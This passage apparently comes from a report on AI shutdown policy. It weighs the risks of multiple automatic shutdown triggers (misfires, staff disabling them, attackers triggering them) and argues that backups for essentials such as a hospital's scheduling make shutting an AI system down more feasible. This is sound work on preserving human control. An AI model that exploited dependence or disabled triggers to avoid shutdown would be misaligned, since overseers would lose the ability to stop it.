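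Each extra shutdown switch adds risks. If three automatic triggers each misfire once a year, the organisation will have about three needless shutdowns a year, and staff may start to disable the triggers. An attacker could also set one off to disrupt the organisation. In RAND's American exercises, participants who discussed building shutdown switches into many products raised concerns about security and civil rights.

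The greatest harm from shutting down an AI system may come from people's dependence on it. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know that people will still have food, medicine and electricity, and so recommends investing in backups for these first. The same reasoning applies to a single organisation. A hospital that has practised working for a day without its scheduling agent can switch it off on a weak suspicion, but if the staff no longer know how to arrange appointments themselves, they have a strong reason to leave it running until they are sure something is wrong.
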